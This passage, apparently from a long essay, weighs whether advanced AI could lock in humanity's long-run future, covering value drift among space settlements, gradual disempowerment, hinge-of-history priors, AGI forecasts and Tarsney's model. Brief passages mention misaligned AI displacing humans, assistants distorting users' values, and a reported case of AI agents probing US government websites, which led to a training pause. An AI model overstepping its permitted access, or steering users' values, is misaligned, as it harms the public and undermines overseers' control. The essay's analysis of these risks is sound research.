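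The division might also happen soon after AI began to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival. But permanent ownership of a star system doesn't by itself lock in what happens there, because a settlement could keep its star for a billion years and still change its values every century.

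### Settlements that drift apart

A message would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no central government could supervise its settlements at that distance. Critics of lock-in conclude that the settlements would develop in different directions, whatever their founders wanted.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each expedition could carry the same stable values and check them locally. If two branches later met and had different habits, they could settle their differences with a procedure both had carried from the start. A civilization that cared mainly about survival could also stay in a few neighbouring star systems, where messages take only a few years. The reply depends on keeping goals stable inside each settlement, with an extremely low failure rate. Among a million settlements, even a one in a thousand chance of drifting would produce about a thousand with different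 values. If those spread faster than the others, they could take a large share of the remaining space.

Drift would therefore make it harder to lock in one set of values everywhere. But it could permanently rule out other futures, including any in which all of civilization makes decisions together. Suppose ships leave at 99 per cent of light speed, and a century later everyone at home agrees that letting them go was a mistake. A radio message would need about 9,900 years to catch up with them. The crews could then ignore it, and any force sent to stop them would be further behind. Eventually no message could reach some of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will prevent travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies.

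So the departure of independent settlers could be a branch point even if nobody could foresee what any settlement would become. Its effect on the total value of the future would depend on how the settlements changed. If they changed independently, good and bad outcomes would partly average out. If competition pushed them all in the same direction, the decision to let them leave separately could determine almost all of that value.

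### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler wouldn't have to solve all these problems at once. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks it may already be possible to begin this process.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why the first steps might be attractive. Leaders could spread the effort over time and develop the necessary technology as they went along. AI might also speed up inventions and wars so much that leaders would need a far more stable society just to live out their natural lifetimes. Once they had achieved that, additional stability might take little extra effort.

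Starting from 10 years, 30 doublings lead to a period of about 10.7 billion years, more than twice the present age of the Earth. If the risk of losing power is the same at each doubling, the chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − risk)^30

| Risk of losing power at each doubling | Chance of surviving 10 doublings (last period about 10,000 years) | 20 doublings (10 million years) | 30 doublings (10 billion years) |
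|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower each time | 72% | 64% | 62% |

In the first three rows, the risks add up without limit, so the order eventually falls. In the last row, the sum of the risks is finite, so the order's chance of surviving never drops below about 60 per cent, however long the period. The risk also comes early when measured in years, since the leaders would face the first three of the 30 doublings within 150 years.

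A 1 per cent risk per doubling requires the yearly risk to keep dropping, because each doubling covers a longer period than the one before. The yearly risk can be about one in 2,000 during the first extension, which lasts 20 years, but only about one in a trillion during the last. Past regimes showed no comparable drop. For an ancient empire with an average lifetime of 220 years and a constant yearly risk, the chance of falling was about 9 per cent over 20 years, 30 per cent over 80 years and 77 per cent over 320.

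Every cause of collapse would therefore have to become rarer about as fast as the periods grew. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at roughly one in a million per year. A cause that stayed at that level would add only about 1 per cent to the risk at the tenth doubling, but by the twentieth it would be almost certain to end the order. The rulers, or whatever replaced them, would also have to keep wanting power. Some causes may be beyond their control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard contact with a powerful alien civilization as the main exception to their argument, though they don't expect it to happen for billions of years.

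A quiet past, like the historical records of other societies, would be weak evidence that a political order was safe. An order that had lasted 1,000 years could still face a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, in which case it would almost certainly fall within the next 2,000. To keep the risk per doubling low, the rulers would need to understand the causes of collapse well enough to remove them in advance. They would also need to survive their early mistakes.

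MacAskill describes a coherent process by which a short period of power could become a very long one. But the numbers in the table are only illustrations. Risks of 1 per cent and 20 per cent lead to almost opposite conclusions, and nobody has evidence that the true risk would be closer to the lower figure.

### Losing control without a ruler

People could also lose control of the future without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced to, which gives them reasons to educate people and listen to them.

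If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and their power to strike. Governments would raise most of their taxes from AI companies, and automated police could stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens. Companies and countries would replace people one decision at a time because those that refused would fall behind, so this could happen without any AI system rebelling.

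Kulveit and colleagues argue that using politics to correct the economy, or the economy to correct politics, often just moves the problem. If the state shared out the profits from AI among people without jobs, they would depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Countries that limited AI to protect human influence might also become weaker than countries that didn't. People could remain rich for a long time while losing their say over what happened next.

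*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants distort what their users would otherwise value, and these teams still outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it.

The argument from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence with no realistic way to restore it. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found oil in 1969. This is a single case, but it suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can sometimes survive it.

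If competition removed human influence in every possible history, gradual disempowerment would be an attractor, and early decisions would affect only when it happened. It could be part of a branch point if early rules prevented it in some histories, or if the way humans lost influence affected what the automated economy did afterward.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen disempowerment and neglect those that would slow it. As people lost jobs and freedoms, they would form movements, strike, vote for restrictions or rebel. AI would also spread differently across countries because their laws and institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI could even change its development before it arrived.

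Jedlička's historical examples support the claim that people resist, but not that they win. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, yet he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters demanded limits on AI when they went on strike in 2023. They had leverage because studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, before that happens.

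People also have to notice that they are losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control over military systems might decline so gradually that no one would notice until people had already given up their authority. Differences between countries would help only if those that kept humans in charge could defend themselves against the rest.

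Jedlička allows that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. He adds that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. If his criticism is right, a smooth decline is less likely and the outcome is harder to predict. His criticism gives less reason to think the outcome would be reversible, because a conflict over AI could decide who controls the automated forces afterwards.

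### What remains if nothing can be locked in

Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and admitted that he had not examined it thoroughly. He thought that if lock-in were impossible, AI would still bring explosive technological progress, and digital people or misaligned AI would still replace humans as the main force in world events. This century would be the last chance to shape that change, even if billions of unpredictable years followed.

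That is a strong reason to care how the change goes, since it could determine how billions of people live or whether they survive, but it is a weaker reason to expect the change to influence the distant future. Humans might never regain their position, but if their successors' values kept changing unpredictably, how those successors took over might eventually make no difference to how good the future was.

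Karnofsky also describes three long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they chose, military competition might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, much as in Darwinian convergence, or the future might remain open. He argues that if all three are possible and this century determines which one happens, the choice would be hugely important even if the future stayed open, because one of the other two could easily have happened instead.

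This second argument still depends on lock-in or lasting competition being possible, so it can't replace the claim that Karnofsky calls weak. It also suggests that an open future may be hard to preserve, because a society that rejects lock-in today could accept it later and might then be unable to reverse the decision. Karnofsky suggests that people might need to take specific measures to prevent both lock-in and unlimited competition. If those measures had to work forever, keeping the future open would itself require an institution that nobody could overthrow.

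## Whether the period around advanced AI is unique

Even if the arrival of AGI is a branch point, it may not be the largest one, and it is unique only if no other is nearly as large. The case for lock-in supports the claim that it is a branch point, but comparing it with other periods requires separate evidence.

### How much variance other periods could resolve

V, the value of the long-run future, has all its variance before history begins and none when history ends. Suppose the variance starts at 100 units, and the expected amount remaining is 67 after one period, 40 after the next and zero after the last. The three periods' shares of the original variance are then 33, 27 and 40 per cent. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, because each period starts with the variance the previous one left, so the intermediate numbers cancel. No share can be negative, because learning more never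 increases the variance on average, though a particular surprise can.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates this century's share at about a third. Two later centuries could then each resolve as much as this one, or one could resolve twice as much, though he doesn't draw this inference himself. Or thousands of later centuries could each resolve a tiny amount, in which case no future century would come close to this one. Only a share above one half would guarantee that this century was the largest branch point. A share above two thirds would guarantee that no other century resolved even half as much.

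MacAskill's figure also refers only to the variance that remains today. If past events had already resolved half of the original total, this century would account for only a sixth of that total, and some past century could have accounted for more.

A share of one third can describe two different situations. This century might be certain to settle a third of what matters, such as one of three equally important institutions. Alternatively, a single event might settle everything and have a one in three chance of happening this century. If it has the same chance in each later century, provided it hasn't already happened, the shares for the first four centuries are 33, 22, 15 and 10 per cent. They fall because the event is increasingly likely to have happened already. Every possible history would then have exactly one branch point, and the later centuries' shares would only reflect uncertainty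 about its date.

The share of the variance that extinction risk contributes depends on what would happen to the survivors. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, at about one in six. If avoiding such a catastrophe always led to an equally good future, whether one happened this century would account for all of the variance. If the survivors' future were still equally likely to be good or worthless, it would account for only a seventh.

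### The argument from priors

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at "the hinge of history", because new technologies have made the next few centuries humanity's most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tests a related claim about people's influence, which he measures by how much good, in expectation, they could do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later.

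This is different from asking whether a period is a branch point. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole future of humanity but has no way of knowing it. Such a person lives at a pivotal time but has little influence in MacAskill's sense. People alive when AGI arrives could be in the same position if they understood too little about what they were deciding.

MacAskill asks whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million. If people settled just 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance would be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes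 in a row.

MacAskill thinks we should be suspicious of our own reasoning when we seem to be living at the hinge of history. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but if someone deals a pack in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. Our reasoning could be biased because we notice the events around us more than those of other periods, and because people who want action against a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king did unify China, but his dynasty fell within about fifteen years.

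### A worked update

MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), estimates how much the evidence should raise the probability that we live at the hinge of history. Suppose people living at the hinge would certainly see strong evidence of it, and people in one out of every hundred other centuries would see evidence that seemed equally strong. Seeing such evidence then multiplies the odds by 1/0.01, or 100, so a prior probability of one in 100,000 rises to about one in 1,000.

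He considers one century in a hundred a cautious assumption. The beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the two world wars could all have convinced people that they lived at the decisive moment. If ten centuries in a hundred produced such evidence, the evidence would multiply the odds by only 10.

| Prior probability | Odds multiplied by 10 | Odds multiplied by 100 |
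|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |

MacAskill notes that a medical trial with a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 3, under reasonable assumptions. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would require multiplying the odds by about ten million. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be that strong. His argument is persuasive if the prior is so low, but the last two rows of the table show how much it depends on the prior.

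### Priors for events that can happen only once

Those two rows use priors that Toby Ord proposed in reply to MacAskill's post. Ord objected to treating every future century alike. Extinction or a complete lock-in can happen only once, so the chance that it happens in a given century falls as we look further ahead.

Ord suggested Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when an event has the same unknown chance of happening in each period. If every value of that chance is equally plausible at the start, and the event hasn't happened in n periods, the probability that it happens in the next one is

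1/(n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of about one in 2,000. Ord thought it better to count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting lives raises the chance to about 5 per cent. He prefers a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives the wrong answer when asking who is most influential. If only three people ever live, the rule gives the first a one-half chance of being the most influential, the second a one-third chance if it wasn't the first, and the third a one-quarter chance if it was neither. The total probability is only three quarters, but it should be one because one of the three must be the most influential. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for superlatives in a population of known size. He meant it for events such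 as extinction, which would make the century in which they occurred a strong candidate for the most influential.

Ord's rule therefore seems better suited to the question of branch points, and MacAskill's prior to the question of who has the most influence. But MacAskill also objected that the rule depends on when we start counting, and this objection is harder to answer. Counting from the industrial revolution, about three centuries ago, gives a chance of one in five. Counting from the first farmers gives about one in 110, and from the first mammals about one in two million. Ord suggested first judging how long each kind of event would take to have an even chance of happening. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend mostly on judgements about technology instead of on the prior.

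### Counting an uncertain number of people

Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and spread to the stars, while Parfit thought the present decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

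Mogensen therefore treats the size of the future population as uncertain. If N is the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last, that alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

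The same reasoning has a larger effect if we compare centuries instead of people. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it is the most influential one left, since there would be no others. Any such estimate has to be based on evidence about war, engineered diseases and AI, but a prior about vast future populations can't rule it out.

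MacAskill also makes an argument that doesn't rely on priors. He thinks people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing about the risk from asteroids, and thought that slavery was natural. Knowledge will probably keep growing, so people in later centuries should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

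Mogensen points out that this argument implies we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, which is the kind of claim MacAskill's prior makes improbable. It also seems odd that later people would have more influence when earlier people can affect everything that happens to them. Much depends on what counts as direct spending rather than investment, which Mogensen finds unclear. Knowledge also helps only if something important is still undecided. If AGI led to lock-in this century, people a thousand years from now might know exactly what their ancestors should have done but be unable to do it themselves.

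### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill considers rapid economic and technological change the best argument that the present is unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output per atom in the galaxy would be about 10^19 times what the whole world produces today. Growth must therefore slow within a period very short compared with a million years. While growth is fast, people make discoveries quickly, so they are more likely to find a technology that determines the rest of history.

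The comparison with atoms makes such growth hard to believe but not strictly impossible, since economic output measures value, not quantities of matter. But the argument applies to a period of up to 10,000 years, not to a particular century. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, and we divide this equally among a hundred centuries, ours gets 0.1 per cent.

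AI could strengthen the argument, because faster growth can't continue for as long. At 30 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach the same absurd size in about 750 years. Dividing the 10 per cent among those centuries would give each more than 1 per cent.

Our era is also unusual because humanity lives on one planet. The world economy is tiny compared with what a civilization spread among the stars might have, so a given amount of money is a larger fraction of the total. Anyone can send a message to almost anyone else in less than a second, while a message to the nearest star would take four years. But this again doesn't single out our century, because, as MacAskill warned, humanity could remain on Earth for tens of thousands of years and then spend a long time within the solar system, where messages would take only hours.

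MacAskill concluded that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that they probably haven't been born yet. His more recent work gives this century greater importance. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI, starting in the next ten years at over one in three. The two views are compatible if people today know too little to steer the change. But it is hard to expect one century to resolve a third of the variance and still regard it as an ordinary century among millions.

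### Rival branch points in the past

Farming changed how nearly everyone lived. But people began farming independently in several places, so its invention probably resolved little uncertainty about whether humanity would ever have farms and cities. Its timing may have resolved more, since it helped determine which peoples later conquered others.

Industry is a stronger candidate because it began only once. It spread around the world before any other region could develop it separately, so we have no second case to compare. MacAskill thinks that a civilization that collapsed could industrialise again. One objection is that we have used the most accessible fossil fuels, but he points out that one American coal mine still has more recoverable coal than the world used between 1770 and 1830. If he is right, industry was likely to come eventually, and the main uncertainty was who would industrialise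 first and which values their power would help to spread.

Few people at the time could have used that opportunity. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, Tobias Baumann imagines an altruist living in 1700. He thinks that even if this person knew the industrial revolution was coming, they would struggle to find a specific way to change its result. The industrial revolution could be one of history's largest branch points even though people in 1700 had little influence over it.

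Nuclear weapons are different because people understood the danger almost immediately. As Mogensen notes, Ord regards their invention as the point when human-made risks to humanity's survival first exceeded natural ones. But the risk is spread over many years. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war that ends civilization is 0.1 per cent, and that the survivors' future is equally likely to be good or worthless. Each century would then resolve about 9 per cent of the variance remaining at its start. Such a risk would matter greatly without making any one century unique. The decisive event might instead be an agreement or invention that ended the danger.

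The 2019 post also lists the founding of the major religions, the writing of the US Constitution, the Second World War and the Cold War. These events may have determined which values are powerful today, but their long-run importance depends partly on whether AGI makes those values permanent or replaces them.

### Rival branch points in the future

Several of the possible future branch points in MacAskill's post don't require AGI. One religion might outcompete every other belief, a last world war might leave a single global culture, or countries might form a world government with a constitution that lasts. Any of these could happen centuries from now if AGI doesn't lock in an outcome first.

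Whether AGI's arrival is a unique branch point depends partly on how soon space settlement follows. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, suggests that widespread settlement might become possible soon after AGI. If both happened within a few decades, it would make sense to treat them as one period. If people remained near Earth for another 20,000 years, dividing up the stars would be a second branch point, and possibly a larger one, because the first settlers might be able to keep what they claimed.

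Contact with aliens would probably come much later. If MacAskill's 50 per cent estimate for aliens reaching our part of the universe is right, a civilization that expands from Earth has a substantial chance of meeting another one. If territory is easy to defend, contact might settle only where the border runs, leaving earlier decisions intact on both sides. Otherwise, it could undo billions of years of apparent lock-in. We have no experience to help us judge how likely this is.

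Some people doubt that any lasting outcome is near. Baumann guesses that civilization, if it doesn't go extinct, has a less than 50 per cent chance of reaching a steady state within 1,000 years. That is less than 7 per cent per century if the chance is constant. By comparison, a one in three chance per century would make a steady state about 98 per cent likely within 1,000 years. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by contrast, considers lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction.

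Baumann bases his guess on two reasons. He thinks we should be suspicious of the idea that our generation has a unique role, and he doubts that advanced AI is "around the corner". The first reason is a version of the argument from priors and has the same weaknesses. A reader responded to the second by pointing out that AI arriving in 30 or 40 years would still be very close on a historical scale, and Baumann accepted the point. He also allowed that technology might compress thousands of years of change into a short time, which would give people alive today more influence. The same reader doubted that they would gain influence, because if events moved much faster than people could follow, people would probably have lost most of their power already.

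### When AGI might arrive

MacAskill's essay on persistent path-dependence relied on a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Newer forecasts are similar. In August 2025, the median answer to Metaculus's question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was July 2032. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was June 2033, with about a 75 per cent chance by mid-2045. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032. Metaculus's definition of AGI is less demanding than AI that matches humans at every task.

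Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

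The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published evidence that advanced AI may arrive sooner. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance in May 2026 that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

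These forecasts concern different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. They still disagree by decades, which matters a lot to anyone deciding what to do now, but less to whether this century is a branch point. If all of MacAskill's one third depends on AGI arriving by 2100, replacing his 90 per cent chance of that with the panel's 80 per cent lowers the total only from 33 to about 30 per cent. There is much more doubt about what would happen after AGI arrived, which none of these forecasts covers.

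### Whether people can change the timing

People can influence when a branch point occurs if they can choose when to develop the technology that causes it. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests temporarily banning claims to resources in space and delaying AGI through international agreements, such as limits on the computing power used to train AI. The delay would give people more time to consider decisions they might not be able to reverse.

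In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill discusses the obstacles to slowing an intelligence explosion. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other might gain by racing ahead. Improvements in software would be especially hard to restrict because they don't require visible new factories. But he thinks most leaders would want to slow a very rapid explosion, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their own positions. Each country would also probably discover quickly if the other sped up and could then respond, which makes cooperation easier to maintain than if each had to choose once, in secret.

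A country with a large lead could also slow down without falling behind. MacAskill suggests that it might secure its rivals' agreement by promising to share the benefits, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. But a single leading project could concentrate power and cause the lock-in that slowing down was meant to delay, unless several companies or countries shared control.

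By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. The same month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. These events show that a company can stop for a while, but not yet that competitors or governments would all stop together, or for long enough to delay AGI by years.

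Delay is also risky if other dangers continue in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a good long-run future, and each year before it arrives carries a 0.1 per cent risk of some other catastrophe that destroys civilization. If only the long-run outcome matters, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it raises the 50 per cent chance to more than about 50.5 per cent. A pause could easily achieve that if people used it to make AI safer or government more accountable, but it could make the outcome worse if it only gave the advantage to a more reckless developer.

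Slowing the change could also lengthen the period in which people make the important decisions. If it took fifty years instead of five, voters could replace their leaders several times, and companies and governments could correct some early mistakes. Just as much uncertainty might be resolved overall, but less of it each year.

MacAskill also proposes making new laws and institutions temporary, so that early decisions don't become final by default. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. The whole AGI transition might take less than five years, so MacAskill suggests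 that some laws could expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, instead of on a fixed date.

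## Models and observations that would tell the cases apart

Someone who thinks AGI will make a few decisions permanent should expect to see different things from someone who thinks the effects of those decisions will fade. Most positions in the debate fit one of four cases:

- **Ergodic.** The effects of past events on what matters eventually fade, and AI doesn't change this.
- **Always path-dependent.** Long before AI, some early events had permanent effects on important features of civilization.
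- **Path-dependent from AI onward.** Earlier effects mostly faded, but AI lowers switching rates so far that some later effects will last.
- **Unpredictable.** New ideas and inventions keep changing what is possible, so no period ever settles much about the long-run future, and even the long-run frequencies of different outcomes keep shifting.

| Case | The past | The coming decades | A simulated rerun |
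|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Shocks fade, and separate societies become alike in important ways | Leaders, firms and regimes lose their positions about as often as before | Runs from different starting points end with the same mix of outcomes |
| Always path-dependent | Some important differences never fade | AI spreads existing differences without a sudden drop in switching rates | Runs that differ early never converge, and copies made in 1900 already share much of their outcome |
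| Path-dependent from AI onward | Much the same as in the ergodic case | Switching rates drop in several areas at once and keep dropping | Copies made in 1900 end in many different ways, while copies made after AGI mostly repeat one ending |
| Unpredictable | New kinds of society appear that earlier records gave no reason to expect | Inventions keep upsetting whatever seemed settled | Copies made at any date go on diverging |

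As the table shows, historical research can test only whether history was path-dependent all along. Better natural experiments on old cities or institutions can't distinguish an ergodic history from one that becomes path-dependent with AI, because the two have almost the same past. Different features of civilization may fit different cases.

Reruns would be more informative, but only if they varied the starting state. *Global Stability Properties of the Climate* (2019), a paper on climate physics, explains that if a system has several attractors and random disturbances, runs from an identical starting state can spend very long times in very different conditions. Different endings from the same starting state would therefore show only that chance matters. Testing whether the starting state matters would take many runs from each of several starting states.

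To find a branch point, we could copy a simulated world a thousand times in 1900, again in 2030 and again in 2100, and give each copy different random events. If the copies from 2030 ended in as many ways as those from 1900, but nearly all the copies from 2100 ended the same way, most of the uncertainty would have been resolved between 2030 and 2100. However, a simulation would show only what its rules imply. The models researchers have built are also much simpler than this one.

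### Tarsney's model of a lasting difference

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether trying to influence the far future can do more good than helping people now. In his example, the good outcome is that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now somewhere in the part of the universe that can be reached from Earth, and someone spends $1 million to raise its probability.

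After those thousand years, other events can cancel the difference the money made. A war could destroy the civilization that the money had saved. If civilization had instead died out, another intelligent species could evolve and replace it. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", and they have the same effect as the redraws in the two-state world. If they happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

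The expected value of the attempt is

p × ∫ [ vₑ + vₛ × n(s(t − t₁)) ] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral runs from t = 0, a thousand years from now, to the end of the period in which the universe can support life. The expression in square brackets is the value per year of being in state S, which grows as civilization settles more stars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the probability of S | 2 × 10^-14 |
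| vₑ | Value per year on Earth | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Value per year for each settled star | 30,000 units |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of light speed |
| t₁ | Start of settlement | 0 |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light-years | About 200 billion in the Milky Way, and far fewer for the same volume beyond it |
| End of the integral | When the last stars burn out | 10^14 years |

One unit is 10,000 years of healthy life, roughly what Tarsney thinks $1 million could provide today through public health programmes. The attempt to influence the far future is therefore the better choice if its expected value is more than one unit.

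He chose most of these numbers to make that difficult. To get p, he supposed that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

He calculates the result for many values of r rather than estimating r, which he considers both the most important number and the hardest to know.

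| Average time between cancelling events | Expected value with space settlement | Expected value if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |

With space settlement, the conclusion flips when r, the rate of cancelling events, is about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or one event every 83 million years.

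The threshold with space settlement changes little when the other numbers change. If cancelling events become ten times rarer, the difference lasts ten times as long, and civilization has time to reach about a thousand times as many stars. The expected value therefore grows about 10,000-fold, as it does between the second and third rows of the table. For the same reason, making p 10,000 times larger would raise the threshold only about tenfold. The argument depends much more on how long effects last than on how much anyone can change at the start.

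### What happens if the rate falls

Tarsney keeps r constant partly to make the model simpler and partly because he wanted assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He also argues that although people may face less danger once they have survived the next few centuries, hardly anyone a hundred years ago could have imagined the dangers that worry people most today, and future technology may bring others. Finally, his calculation begins a thousand years from now, when any unusually dangerous period may be over.

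A falling rate can reverse the result. Suppose r starts at one in a thousand per year and halves every thousand years. The expected number of cancelling events over the whole future is then about 1.4, with a 24 per cent chance that none ever happens. With Tarsney's other numbers, the first million years alone are worth about 3 million units, compared with 0.00034 for the whole future if r stays at one in a thousand. A rate that never approaches zero can also reverse the result, as long as it drops far below the threshold before the first cancelling event.

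Uncertainty about a constant rate has a similar effect, as Tarsney points out. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per year. Our initial estimate is the average of the two, about one in 2,000. If 10,000 years pass without a cancelling event, the higher rate is almost certainly wrong, and our estimate drops to about one in a million, although the true rate never changed. A long calm period could therefore mean either that civilization had become more stable or that it had been stable all along. To tell which, we would need to know why no cancelling events had happened.

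This uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism if we simply maximise expected value. Tarsney assumes a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles space, and a one in a thousand chance, if it does, that r is no more than one in a million. These small chances raise the expected value to about 47 units. But nearly all of that value comes from possibilities with a combined probability of one in a million, and Tarsney worries that basing our decisions on them may be fanatical.

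We can't tell from the model alone which kind of history we live in. If AGI arrived this century and made institutions very stable, r would already be low when Tarsney's calculation began, and the result would be the same as if it had always been low. Tarsney suggests that reforms to values and institutions are easier to undo than extinction, so r is probably higher for them. Lock-in through AI would narrow this gap.

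Tarsney also separates two objections that are easy to confuse. According to the "control challenge", even someone who knew the chances of every result of every action could not substantially improve the far future. The "epistemic challenge" is that such a person could, but we can't, because we don't know which actions would work. An ergodic history would support the control challenge, while an unpredictable one would support the epistemic challenge. Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible. He suggests that a person with that much knowledge could write a book of instructions for improving civilization, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. This seems right if any actions can have lasting effects, but in a strictly ergodic history the book's influence would fade too.

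### A single measure of social complexity

Estimating r, or any other switching rate, requires data on many societies over long periods. The largest attempt to collect such data is Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. Turchin, Currie and colleagues used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018) to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They recorded 51 variables at 100-year intervals and combined them into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money.

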